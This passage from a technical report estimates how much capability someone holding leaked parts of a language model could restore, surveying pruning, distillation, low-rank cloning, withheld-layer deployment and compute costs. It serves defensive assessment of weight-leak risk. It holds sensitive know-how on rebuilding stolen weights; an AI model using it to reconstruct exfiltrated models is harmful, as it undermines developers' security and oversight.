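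7. Unsafe and harmless requests, with separate refusal rates, on a copy retrained without safety examples. Someone should also read the answers to the unsafe requests and judge whether they would be of any use.
8. The task that causes the most concern, with training data for that task in the mix. At least some of the test questions should look nothing like the training data, or the result will measure familiarity with the test.

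## Estimating what a large retraining budget restores

Almost any holder can carry out a short retraining run. A run of ten billion tokens or more takes many processors or a long time, and the published examples come mostly from companies and universities that cut down a large model to get a cheap small one. These longer runs restore much more capability than short ones. The copy usually matches or beats models of the same size that other developers trained from scratch on far more text. The best copies come close to the original on standard tests, though none equals it on all of them.

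### What a large run costs

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also works backwards through the model to find the gradients, which takes about twice as many operations again. For a copy with N parameters and D tokens of text, the total is therefore

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

If a teacher with N_T parameters supplies the targets, it only has to run forward on the same text, which adds

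$$C_{\text{teacher}} \approx 2N_TD$$

Take a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model that has 4.5 billion parameters left, about what remains of Llama-3.1-8B without half its layers. Retraining it on 94 billion tokens costs

$$6 \times 4.5\times10^{9} \times 94\times10^{9} \approx 2.5\times10^{21}$$

operations, and running the intact model as its teacher costs

$$2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 94\times10^{9} \approx 1.5\times10^{21}$$

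Training the 8-billion-parameter model itself on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 180 times the sum of the two. The table gives the computation needed for other budgets with the same copy. The last column assumes A100 processors running at 40% of their rated speed.

| Tokens | Copy alone | Copy and teacher | Processor-days with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 40 |
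| 94 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 375 |
| 400 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² | 1,600 |

Measured speeds agree fairly well with the rule. In *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) processed 84,000 tokens per second with a teacher, compared with 146,000 in ordinary training of a model of the same size, so the teacher cut the speed to 58%. The rule predicts 60% for one of the pairs they used, a student with 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. But the 40% figure may be optimistic. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter copy at 77,000 tokens per second on 16 processors. At that speed, 50 billion tokens take seven and a half days, or 120 processor-days, compared with the 75 processor-days the rule predicts.

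In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, so a very large copy can take little compute to retrain. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA describes a copy with 74 billion parameters that uses 9 billion per token. The original model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. By the rule, retraining this copy with the original as teacher takes less than twice as much compute per token as retraining the 4.5-billion-parameter copy above, although this copy is 16 times as large.

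### Retraining on ordinary text

Xia and colleagues cut Llama-2-7B to 2.7 billion and to 1.3 billion parameters. They attached an adjustable switch to each layer, attention head, feed-forward unit and coordinate of the running vector. They trained the switches and the weights together on 0.4 billion tokens, with a penalty that pushed the number of switches left on toward the counts in the target architecture. They deleted the parts whose switches were off and trained the rest, without a teacher model, on 50 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the first LLaMA models' training data.

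The table compares averages over 11 tests, nine of them multiple choice.

| Model | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA, 2.7B | 50 billion | 56.7 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 | 1 trillion | 55.7 |
| INCITE-Base-3B | 800 billion | 54.7 |
| Sheared LLaMA, 1.3B | 50 billion | 51.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 trillion | 50.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 300 billion | 48.9 |

The smaller copy leads TinyLlama by only one point, but TinyLlama was trained on more tokens, even if we count the 2 trillion used to train Llama-2-7B toward the copy's total. So cutting a model down may have an advantage beyond reusing training that someone else has already done.

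The copies recovered at different speeds on different kinds of text. Xia and colleagues estimated the loss a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model would have reached if trained from scratch. Their copy had a lower loss than this estimate on GitHub code and a higher one on C4 web pages, so they raised the share of C4 in the training text from 15% to 49%. Despite their low loss on code, the copies were not good at programming. The 2.7-billion-parameter copy solved 4.9% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 10.4% for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2. That copy was retrained on only about 0.4 billion tokens of GitHub code, so a holder who cared about programming could probably do better with a different mixture.

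### Retraining with the original as teacher

In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) added a teacher to the retraining. They built their Minitron models from Nemotron-4, which has 15.6 billion parameters. They ran 1,024 text samples through it to see which attention heads, feed-forward units and coordinates of the running vector were most active. Minitron 8B keeps all 32 layers but narrows them, reducing the running vector from 6,144 coordinates to 4,096 and each feed-forward part from 24,576 units to 16,384. They made Minitron 4B by cutting the 8B copy again.

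Each copy then trained on 94 billion tokens, less than 3% of the original amount. It learned only from the teacher's probabilities and not from the words that actually came next. If the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the copy gives it p_S(v), the loss at each position in the text is

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

This is zero only when the two agree on every token in the vocabulary.

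| Test | Minitron 8B (94 billion tokens) | Nemotron-3 8B (3.8 trillion) | Llama-3 8B (over 15 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 54.7 | 65.3 |
| HellaSwag | 80.7 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| GSM8K | 51.3 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 20.7 | 28.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 35.2 | 27.0 | 42.4 |

Nemotron-3 is an older NVIDIA model, so part of the gap probably comes from better training text rather than the method. Llama-3 is the harder comparison, and Minitron 8B roughly equals it with about 160 times fewer training tokens, not counting those used to train the larger model it was pruned from. Minitron 4B is less impressive. It scored 58.6 on MMLU, slightly above the 56.5 of the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, but 24.1 on GSM8K, where Qwen2-1.5B scored 58.5.

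Narrowing every layer usually worked better than removing whole layers. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, Muralidharan and colleagues' narrowed copy of the 15B model had a loss of 2.05, while the copy without 16 of its layers had a loss of 2.16 despite having more parameters. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports the same ordering for two copies of Llama-3.1-8B with about 4 billion parameters each. In Chen and colleagues' much shorter runs, however, Llama-3.1-8B did better without some of its layers than with a narrower running vector. A leaked set of whole layers should usually recover a little less than the results for narrowed models suggest.

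A copy's rank among other copies right after pruning poorly predicts its rank after retraining. One Minitron candidate lost four layers and some width, while another lost only width. The candidate with fewer layers started with lower loss but fell behind within about 0.8 billion tokens of retraining.

Other developers have adopted the recipe. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies it to a Polish model, again training only to match the teacher's probabilities. For Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, NVIDIA ranked the experts with the REAP score of Lasby and colleagues, then used a small network to search for the best shape while training the copy on the original's outputs. It also released the result with weights rounded to about two bits, small enough to fit on a 24 GB processor. The original would take up 240 GB at 16 bits, so cutting, distillation and rounding together can fit a retrained copy into about a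 tenth of the space.

### Building a small model from projections of a large one

The methods above delete parts of a model and keep others exactly. Low-Rank Clone, the method of Hao and colleagues, blends all of them. If W_T is one of the teacher's weight matrices, the corresponding matrix of the student is

$$W_S = W_T P$$

where P is a thin matrix that training adjusts. Suppose the teacher's running vector has 3,000 coordinates and the student's has 1,500. Then P has 3,000 rows and 1,500 columns, and every column of the student's matrix is a mixture of all 3,000 columns of the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay frozen. Apart from a few rescaling numbers, only the P matrices learn, and after training the student keeps the products W_S and no longer needs the teacher.

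The loss trains the student to predict the next token, match the teacher's probabilities, and reproduce the teacher's activations inside each layer. Hao and colleagues found that matching the feed-forward activations mattered more than matching the attention activations. Without the attention activations in the loss, the student started slowly but largely caught up, while without the feed-forward activations it stayed behind.

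| Student | Teacher | Tokens | Average | Model of similar size | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 10 billion | 63.5 | SmolLM2-1.7B | 11 trillion | 60.5 |
| 1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 20 billion | 65.0 | Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 63.2 |
| 4B | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 billion | 70.3 | Qwen3-4B | 36 trillion | 70.3 |

These results are remarkable for such short runs, but all nine tests are multiple choice, and the students might do much worse at generating text. One small experiment compares a student with its teacher on recalling facts, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. The teacher scored 0.85 and the student 0.48.

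The average can also hide differences on individual tests. Hao and colleagues made a 2.7-billion-parameter student from Llama-2-7B with 10 billion tokens and compared it with Sheared LLaMA's copy of the same size. Their averages were almost equal, at about 52.6, but Sheared LLaMA was nine points ahead on easy science questions and on physical common sense, while the student was well ahead on two other tests, including one of reading comprehension.

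Someone with only a low-rank copy could not apply the method to the original model, because P mixes columns of the complete matrix W_T and the training also needs the teacher's activations. The method matters when someone has the whole model but can take out only a small file. A student made this way would probably be far more capable than a truncated copy of the same size, so tests of truncated copies may understate how much capability fits under a cap on outgoing data.

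### Inherited weights and the teacher

A copy retrained with a teacher has two advantages over a new model: its inherited weights and the teacher's outputs. Separating their effects requires a comparison with a model that starts from random weights. Muralidharan and colleagues trained several 4-billion-parameter models for this purpose.

| Starting weights | Teacher | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
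| Random | No | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | No | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Cut from the 15B model | No | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Cut from the 15B model | Yes | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Cut from the 8B copy | Yes | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

The inherited weights account for nearly all of the gain on HellaSwag. On MMLU they helped only when the model was trained with a teacher. Muralidharan and colleagues gave the runs without a teacher 50% more tokens to equalize compute. By the compute rule, a teacher of this size should more than double the compute per token, so the comparison probably favours the teacher somewhat. Even so, the randomly initialized model scored close to chance on MMLU after 400 billion tokens.

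No model in this table combines random starting weights with a teacher. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that combination in *SlimQwen*, using a much larger model, Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. They removed the last 12 of its 48 layers, narrowed the running vector by a quarter and merged the 512 experts in each layer into 256, which left 23 billion parameters, with 2 billion used per token. They then trained each version on 120 billion tokens. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

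| Version | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | Programming | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with teacher | 65.1 | 56.0 | 73.4 | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| Inherited weights, no teacher | 72.8 | 64.9 | 81.8 | 67.1 | 70.0 |
| Inherited weights, with teacher | 75.7 | 72.3 | 83.2 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Intact Qwen3-Next | 85.2 | 85.1 | 90.1 | 74.1 | 82.7 |

Inherited weights added 11.8 points when both models had a teacher, while the teacher added 3.5 points when both models had inherited weights. So someone with these weights and plenty of text would do better than someone with unlimited access to the model's outputs but none of its weights. The teacher helped most on BBH, where it added over seven points.

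On MMLU, the Minitron copy trained without a teacher still scored no better than guessing after 150 billion tokens, while the Qwen copy trained without one scored 72.8, though both had kept under 30% of the parameters. Qwen3-Next is a much stronger original, and its copy had 23 billion parameters for storing knowledge, compared with 4 billion in the Minitron copy. The training text probably differed in quality too. The Qwen result seems the better guide for a leak of a current model.

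A model that starts from random weights can catch up with a pruned one if it trains on enough text. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with the shape of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it in several ways, and retrained each pruned copy on 50 billion more. It compared these copies with models of the same shape that started from random weights and trained on either 50 or 250 billion tokens. The scores are averages over eight multiple-choice tests, on which guessing gives about 34%.

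| What they removed | Random, 50 billion | Inherited, 50 billion | Random, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Width, chosen by activity | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Layers and width, by the *Sheared LLaMA* method | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Half of the individual weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

The last column counts the original's training as part of the copy's training budget. That is fair for a developer choosing between the two methods, but someone holding a leaked copy didn't have to train the original. The two columns with 50 billion tokens are the relevant comparison for a leak, and there the models with inherited weights always scored higher. The copy that had lost individual weights but kept its structure scored highest.

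The advantage shrank with longer training and deeper cuts, and practically disappeared when only two of the 32 layers were left. A copy that small has about 1.5 billion parameters, most of them in the embedding and output matrices, and someone holding it might as well train a new model from scratch. For milder cuts, these figures may understate the advantage a real leak would give, because the original was trained on only 200 billion tokens and commercial models are usually trained on many trillions.

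A large budget also makes the choice of experts less important. Lasby and colleagues found that, without retraining, a poor choice destroyed the coding ability of two large models. Tang and colleagues used nine methods of selecting or merging experts to cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 6 billion, then trained each copy on 400 billion tokens. All nine copies scored between 68.7 and 69.7 on MMLU. Programming scores varied more, from 48.0 to 55.3, and no method was best on every test. But all nine methods are designed to keep the most useful experts. It is unknown whether an arbitrary half of the experts would recover as well, so withholding the most important ones may still limit how much capability a well-funded holder can restore.

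### How far the P² law extrapolates

The P² law of Chen and colleagues is the obvious tool for predicting the result of a long retraining run from a short one. In their formula, retraining on D tokens shrinks only one term, which is proportional to $1/D^{\beta}$, and the permanent part of the gap to the intact model depends partly on a constant E. Fit is usually measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For models with missing layers, R² is 0.97 in the Llama family and 0.98 in the Qwen family. For narrowed models, it is 0.99 in the Qwen family but −1.30 in the Llama family, because the 8B Llama model behaved unlike the smaller ones. Chen and colleagues left it out of their tests of extrapolation.

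In those tests, with constants fitted to cuts of about 15% and 25%, the formula predicted the loss after cuts of about a third with an R² of 0.97. Fitted to the first four fifths of each training run, it also predicted the loss in the last fifth well, but that is a very short extrapolation. The longest run had a billion tokens, and a Minitron run is 94 times as long.

The fitted exponents suggest that longer retraining reduces loss slowly. For missing layers, β is 0.23 in the Llama family and 0.21 in the Qwen family. To halve the part of the loss that training can remove, a holder would need about 20 times as many tokens for Llama and 27 times as many for Qwen. Going from 1 billion tokens to 94 billion would still leave more than a third of this removable loss.

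Tang and colleagues' results roughly agree with this. When they raised the budget from 120 to 400 billion tokens, the average test-score gap to the intact model shrank from 9.2 points to 7.7, or by 16%. An exponent of 0.21 to 0.23 would shrink the removable part of the loss by 22% to 24%, and the total gap by less. The agreement could be partly luck, because test scores and loss are different quantities.

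The rest of the formula can't be trusted for long runs or large models. For narrowed models, E is negative, so the formula eventually puts the copy's loss below the original's, which is hard to believe for a model missing a third of its width. For Llama models with missing layers, the permanent part of the gap grows with the size of the original. For a 70-billion-parameter model missing a third of its layers, the constants imply a perplexity at least about three times the original's, however long the training. Yet Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B tolerated layer removal better than smaller models, with only a short retraining run. An assessor can use the exponent to judge whether another tenfold increase in tokens would matter, but should measure the starting point on the actual copy.

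### Whether the copy matches the original or only its own size

The table compares the copies with their own originals. MMLU has been corrected for guessing.

| Copy | Parameters kept | Retraining tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | 53% | 94 billion | 93% | 106% | 89% |
| Minitron 4B | 27% | 94 billion, after the 8B run | 81% | 50% | 66% |
| SlimQwen, 23B | 29% | 400 billion | 87% | 95% | 93% |
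| Sheared LLaMA, 2.7B | 40% | 50 billion | 6% | 18% | 38% |

The share of parameters kept hardly predicts the outcome. Sheared LLaMA kept a larger share than SlimQwen but lost almost everything that Llama-2-7B could do on these three tests. It was retrained without a teacher and on the fewest tokens, but its final size may matter more, since none of the models of about 3 billion parameters in Xia and colleagues' comparison scored above 27% on MMLU either. A copy that keeps 29% of a much larger model's parameters still has enough capacity for most of what these tests require.

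SlimQwen's figures look best on the tests where Qwen3-Next scores near the top of the scale. The copy kept about 82% of the above-chance score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and 83% on BBH. Neither experiment included competition mathematics or long software tasks, which suffered most in shorter runs. Shrestha and colleagues also tested the copy of Llama-3.1-8B from the 94-billion-token example. It did much worse than Minitron 8B, with about half of Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K.

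Losses on ordinary text show the same pattern. Xia and colleagues cut LLaMA-13B to 7 billion parameters, retrained it, and compared it with LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained from scratch. The retrained copy predicted code, Wikipedia and technical questions better than LLaMA-7B, but books and C4 worse. It was worse than the original LLaMA-13B on six of seven kinds of text, all except GitHub code.

Scores from models of the copy's size are thus a better first estimate of its performance after retraining than the original's scores. They are not a guaranteed minimum, since Minitron 4B fell below them in mathematics. The comparison should use current models, because small models improve quickly. Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, scored 68.4 on MMLU in tests by Hao and colleagues, while Nemotron-4, the 15-billion-parameter original behind Minitron, had scored 66.6 a year earlier. Even a perfect restoration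 of Nemotron-4 would have little value to a holder now.

The same budget could instead go into training a publicly available small model further. Xia and colleagues tried this with INCITE-Base-3B, which initially performed much better than their newly cut 2.7-billion-parameter copy. With further training, INCITE soon stopped improving and the copy overtook it. They acknowledge that their settings for INCITE may not have been the best. They also expect the copy's advantage to depend on how much better the model it was cut from is than the small model, and if the small model is already competitive, it may be the better starting point.

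## Correcting for what a leak lacks and a compression study has

Researchers who compress a model for a study have the whole model, choose what to keep, can observe the model's internal activity, and can use the original as a teacher when retraining the smaller version. Someone with a leaked partial copy usually lacks most of these advantages, so published figures for surviving capability tend to be too high for a leak of the same size. The size of the overestimate depends on what else the holder has. Some have only the partial copy, while others can also query the full model as paying users or take the missing parts from a similar open model.

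### The four advantages

| Advantage | Only the partial copy | Can also query the full model | Has a similar open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | No | No | Only if the missing parts are nearly the same in both |
| Choice of what to keep | No | No | No |
| Internal activity | Only up to the first gap | Only up to the first gap | Roughly, if the models are closely related |
| A teacher | No | Yes, usually through written answers only | A substitute, usually a weaker one |

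A researcher with the whole model can try many cuts, test each one and undo those that fail. Whitening and gradient-based repair also need the full matrices. For a leak of raw components or layers, an assessor should therefore start from the results for plain truncation or arbitrary layers, which are much lower than those of the best published methods. A leaked file that is already a finished compressed model needs no such correction.

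The choice of parts can matter even more. Lu and colleagues' retrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing when it was missing eight random layers, but did better when it was missing eight from the end. The holder of a leak has whatever parts happened to get out, so the capability estimate should usually be lowered, sometimes to zero. It should not change if someone who knew which parts mattered selected them.

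A compression researcher can use the full model's internal activity to see which parts matter and as targets for training each layer separately. Because each layer depends only on the ones before it, a copy with the embedding matrix and first ten layers intact reproduces this activity exactly through those layers, but the values are wrong after the first gap. Access to the full model as a paying user doesn't fill in the rest, since it normally provides only text and perhaps a few probabilities. Results that depend on matching the original layer by layer, such as those of Sinha and Fleuret, are therefore too high for nearly every holder of a partial copy.

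How much a teacher helps depends on the length of the run. In Shrestha and colleagues' short runs, learning from the intact model's answers roughly doubled how much capability a Llama copy kept on written tests, while in Tang and colleagues' much longer runs a teacher made far less difference. The estimate for a holder without a teacher should therefore be lowered a lot for a short run and a little for a long one. The estimate for a paying user needs a smaller correction, because Shrestha and colleagues' copies learned from written answers, as a paying user's copy would.

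Developers who compress their own models also have the advantage of the original training text. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) measures how much training it takes to restore a deliberately locked version of Qwen3-0.6B by distillation. Perplexity was still falling at the largest amount of training tested, and even the smallest run took a noticeable share of the training needed to produce a comparable model from scratch. Recovery was also more efficient with text close to the provider's own, which an outsider generally doesn't have. The result covers one small model, and locking is different from removing parts, but it is a reason to lower estimates based on developers' own runs, such as Minitron and SlimQwen. *Sheared LLaMA* needs less correction because it used an open imitation of the original text.

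### Reduced copies that owners hand out on purpose

Some experiments produce copies that are meant to be weak. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposed a way to adapt a private model to a customer's private data. The model's owner sends the customer a reduced copy, with the first two and last two layers unchanged and the middle thinned out. The customer trains the four outer layers and returns them, and the owner puts them into the full model. The scheme protects the owner only if the trained copy remains clearly worse than the full model, so the experiments measure the gap between the two.

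Xiao and colleagues removed layers from the middle of each model, keeping evenly spaced ones. For the two smaller models, they also trained the kept layers to reproduce the original middle section's output, using one thirtieth of the Pile. The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering tests. Guessing would score about 25%, and the last column compares the two tuned models after subtracting that score from each.

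| Model | Layers in the copy | Full model, untuned | Copy, untuned | Copy, tuned | Full model with the tuned layers | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 20 of 48, distilled | 41.9 | 37.7 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 88% |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 of 24, distilled | 42.5 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 90% |
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 | 48.5 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 38% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 | 46.0 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 52.1 | 63% |

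The distilled copies had half the layers of the full models or fewer and performed nearly as well. Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to distill the copies of the two larger models, and those copies did much worse. The share of layers kept was again a poor predictor of how much capability survived, since the OPT-6.7B copy kept the largest share and retained the least capability.

In a separate comparison, distillation closed about three quarters of the perplexity gap between the GPT-2 XL copy and the fully tuned original. After tuning on WikiText-2, the copy had a perplexity of 30.48 without distillation and 17.64 with it, while the original reached 13.58. For OPT-1.3B, distillation closed about half the gap. Part of this gain may come from the extra text, because Xiao and colleagues did not train a copy on the same text without the original's activity as a target. A holder who lacks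 the original's activity would therefore lose at most this gain.

The gap can almost disappear on easy tasks. Xiao and colleagues applied the method to two image models, and the tuned copies came within one percentage point of the full models on all six datasets. A guard who tests a copy only on tasks that small models already do well will learn little about how much capability is missing.

Later work also finds a gap, but a smaller one for better-made copies. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, reduced the rank of the attention matrices in the middle layers and removed some feed-forward units, using gradients to decide what to drop. They report a tuned score of 50.2 for a copy of OPT-6.7B, compared with 35.6 for Xiao and colleagues' copy of the same model. Chance-corrected retention is 83% for the first copy and 38% for the second. If the first copy is the one Yao, Tan and colleagues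 made themselves, it kept about 70% of the parameters in the middle layers, so the two copies are similar in size and most of the difference comes from choosing the parts better.

A low score before tuning was also weak protection. Yao and colleagues compared copies of OPT-1.3B made by five methods. The copy made by their own method scored 27.3 before tuning, barely above guessing, and 45.0 afterwards. The distilled copy from *Offsite-Tuning* started at 39.2 and ended at 46.6. All five ended between 43.2 and 46.6, while the fully tuned original scored 49.9.

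For LLaMA-7B, the tuned copy averaged 52.1 across eight tests and the untuned original averaged 49.8, but the copy's lead comes entirely from WebQuestions, where the original scored zero and tuning raised the copy to 29.6. Without that test, the original leads by 56.9 to 55.3. With the tuned layers plugged in, the full model averaged 58.2 on all eight tests.

Two other methods show similar behaviour. *CRaSh* (2023) found that the full model outperformed the tuned copy at sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. *ScaleOT* (2024) found that reducing the rank of a copy that had already lost layers weakened it further, both before and after tuning. In this line of work, a scheme passes if the full model with the tuned layers beats the tuned copy by any margin. Yao and colleagues' five schemes for OPT-1.3B all passed, but by only 2.4 to 4.8 points. A guard needs a stricter test, such as a comparison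 with the best downloadable model.

The experiments may understate how much capability someone with a leaked copy could recover, because customers trained only the outer four layers and a holder could train everything. But nearly all the tests are multiple choice, and compressed models often lose more on written work, so the results may also overstate how much survives. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the reduced copy.

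### Copies with a few layers withheld

Some vendors would like to install a model on a customer's machines while keeping a few layers in protected hardware. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how well such a customer could replace the hidden layers. They assumed that the customer knows the model's design, has every other layer and can query the full model. They started the missing layers from random values and retrained each copy on about 51,000 examples. The table gives average retention over 16 tests, without correction for guessing.

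| Model | Last layer withheld | First layers withheld | Everything withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% (two of 80 layers) | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% (one of 32) | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% (one of 32) | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% (two of 32) | 22.4% |

The last column is effectively zero, because with everything withheld, the models scored no better than guessing on multiple-choice tests and got nothing right in mathematics or code. Copies that lacked only the first layer or two did no better, although they had at least 94% of the original's layers. The published version of the study, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2025), also concludes that hiding early layers protects a model better than hiding late ones.

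Withholding the last layer did little to protect multiple-choice ability but more to protect the ability to write mathematics solutions and code. Without that layer, Llama-2-70B regained 97% of its MMLU score, 80% of its score on GSM8K mathematics problems and 59% of its score on code. Without its last two layers, it still regained its full MMLU score but only 52% of its GSM8K score. Mistral-7B regained just 31% of its GSM8K score without its last layer. An average over mostly multiple-choice tests therefore understates how well withholding late layers works against someone who wants working mathematics or code.

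The layers worth hiding varied widely between models, so a guard can't assume that a position that is safe in one model is safe in another. In Llama-2-7B, hiding any single layer up to about the 14th kept the retrained copy near the floor. In Mistral-7B, this held up to about the 24th layer, but in Phi-2 it held only for the first pair of layers. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding middle layers gave the most protection.

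The results for middle layers almost certainly overstate the protection. Other researchers have removed single middle layers from Llama-2-7B with little damage. A layer filled with random numbers is worse than no layer, because it adds noise to the running vector that all later layers receive. Huang and colleagues' retraining was too short to undo this. Their examples had at most 512 tokens each, so the whole set held at most about 26 million tokens, and they went through it three to five times. The results for the first layers are more credible, because Men and colleagues found that removing those does severe damage as well.

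Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports hiding early layers. In their simplified transformer, an error in a sufficiently early layer almost always makes the outputs for all tokens point in the same direction, so the tokens can no longer be distinguished. But the transformer in the proof has infinitely many layers and no feed-forward parts, and the replacement layer is in effect random. The theorem doesn't establish how many layers of a real model a guard should withhold, or whether longer training could repair the damage.

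### New models that start from inherited parts

Someone with too few of a model's weights to run it can still use them as a starting point for training a new model. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, tested how much training this saves. They used Inheritune, a method that copies a large model's first layers, embedding matrix and output matrix into a smaller model, then trains the whole smaller model.

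They first trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A new model that started from the first 24 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers matched the full model's loss after 100,000 training steps. A model of the same shape with random starting weights needed about twice as many steps to reach that loss. The result was similar for 18 of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers. GPT-2 Medium needed 16 of its 24 layers. They added these over three rounds of 100,000 steps each, so its smaller version trained longer overall than the randomly initialized model.

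The new model's performance depended heavily on which layers it inherited. Sanyal and colleagues divided a 12-layer GPT-2 into three blocks of four layers and trained a new four-layer model from each. The first and middle blocks both helped, but starting from the last block was about as bad as starting from random weights. Attention in the late layers had degenerated, giving nearly the same average of the earlier text at every position. Unfamiliar inputs right after the embedding matrix can't fully explain the last block's failure, because the middle block worked in the same position.

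The success of the middle block also qualifies the results on withheld layers. A copy without its first layers may be worthless after retraining on 51,000 examples but still save a good deal of work for someone who can afford a run close to full pretraining. The GPT-2 experiments are too small to show how much work it would save for a current model.

Inheriting only parts of layers also helped. A 16-layer version of GPT-2 Medium reached a loss of 2.84 when it inherited only attention weights, 2.85 with only feed-forward weights and 2.80 with both. Inheriting every layer at half its width worked much less well, giving a loss of 3.06 for GPT-2 Large, compared with 2.80 for half the layers at full width. This seems to conflict with Minitron, where narrowed models did better than models with missing layers. But Minitron used the original model's activity to decide which units to keep, and naive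 narrowing may lose this benefit.

Weight subcloning relies on internal activity in the same way. In *Weight Subcloning*, Samragh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) ran 0.003% of the Pile through GPT-2 Large and ranked the coordinates of the running vector by their average size. They kept the 1,024 largest of 1,280 coordinates and removed 12 of the 36 layers from the middle. A narrower layer adds up fewer terms, so they multiplied the weights by √(1,280/1,024), or about 1.12, to keep the outputs at their usual size. They then trained the new model, which reached a perplexity of 12 with about a quarter of the tokens that a randomly initialized model needed.

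They tested the effect of choosing coordinates by activity separately for image models, but not for language models. An image model that inherited coordinates in their original order learned more slowly than one that inherited the most active ones. Someone without the full model has no ranking of coordinates by activity, so the fourfold saving is probably too high for a leak. *PanGu-π Pro* (2024) reports that starting a 1-billion-parameter model from selected layers and units of a 7-billion-parameter one improved both its final performance and its learning speed. Here too, the researchers had the whole large model when they selected the parts.

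These savings apply to fairly short training runs. In *Small LLMs*, the advantage of inherited weights shrank as the training budget grew. A twofold or fourfold saving early in training therefore doesn't mean the holder of a partial copy could build a frontier model for half or a quarter of its cost.

Compression studies can also underestimate what a holder could do, because they are designed to produce a small, fast model and a holder may not care about size. Someone whose copy is missing layers could fill the gaps with new ones and train those. Samragh and colleagues found that duplicating a single middle layer of GPT-2 did little harm, so duplicates could serve as filler. The gain from filling gaps seems small, at least in short runs. *CRaSh* fills them by repeating the remaining layers, and in Yao and colleagues' comparison its tuned copy of OPT-1.3B scored 43.6, against 43.2 for a copy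 with the gaps left open.

### Borrowing from a similar open model

A holder who can borrow the missing parts from an open model may do much better than compression studies suggest, but only if the two models store information in the same way. Samragh and colleagues point out that reordering the coordinates of a model's running vector, and changing every layer to match, gives an equivalent model. Nothing therefore makes two separately trained models keep the same information in the same coordinate, even if their designs are identical. A layer moved from one to the other couldn't process its inputs correctly, because they would be arranged differently from those it was trained on.

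Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which they repaired one language model with layers from an unrelated one. The closest evidence comes from weight subcloning, where GPT-2 Large's weights were a better starting point for training GPT-2 Medium than those of GPT-2 XL, a more accurate model. Samragh and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 Large being closer in shape to GPT-2 Medium. They tested only models from one family, and each new model took all its weights from a single source.

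Parts of models with a common ancestor can often be combined, because fine-tuning usually leaves the arrangement of coordinates nearly unchanged. For example, the Llama-2-13B layers combined in *GPTailor* worked together without retraining. If a leaked model is a fine-tuned version of an open one, the assessor should fill the gaps with the open model's parts and test the combination. The estimate should then go up, since the holder already has a close substitute for every missing part.

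If the developer trained the model from scratch, someone with a partial copy can still use an unrelated open model as a teacher, but Salim and colleagues gained little when they used a Gemma model to retrain a Llama copy. Unless a test on the actual copy shows otherwise, an assessor should treat this holder much like one who has only the partial copy.

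## A worked estimate and how to set a limit from it

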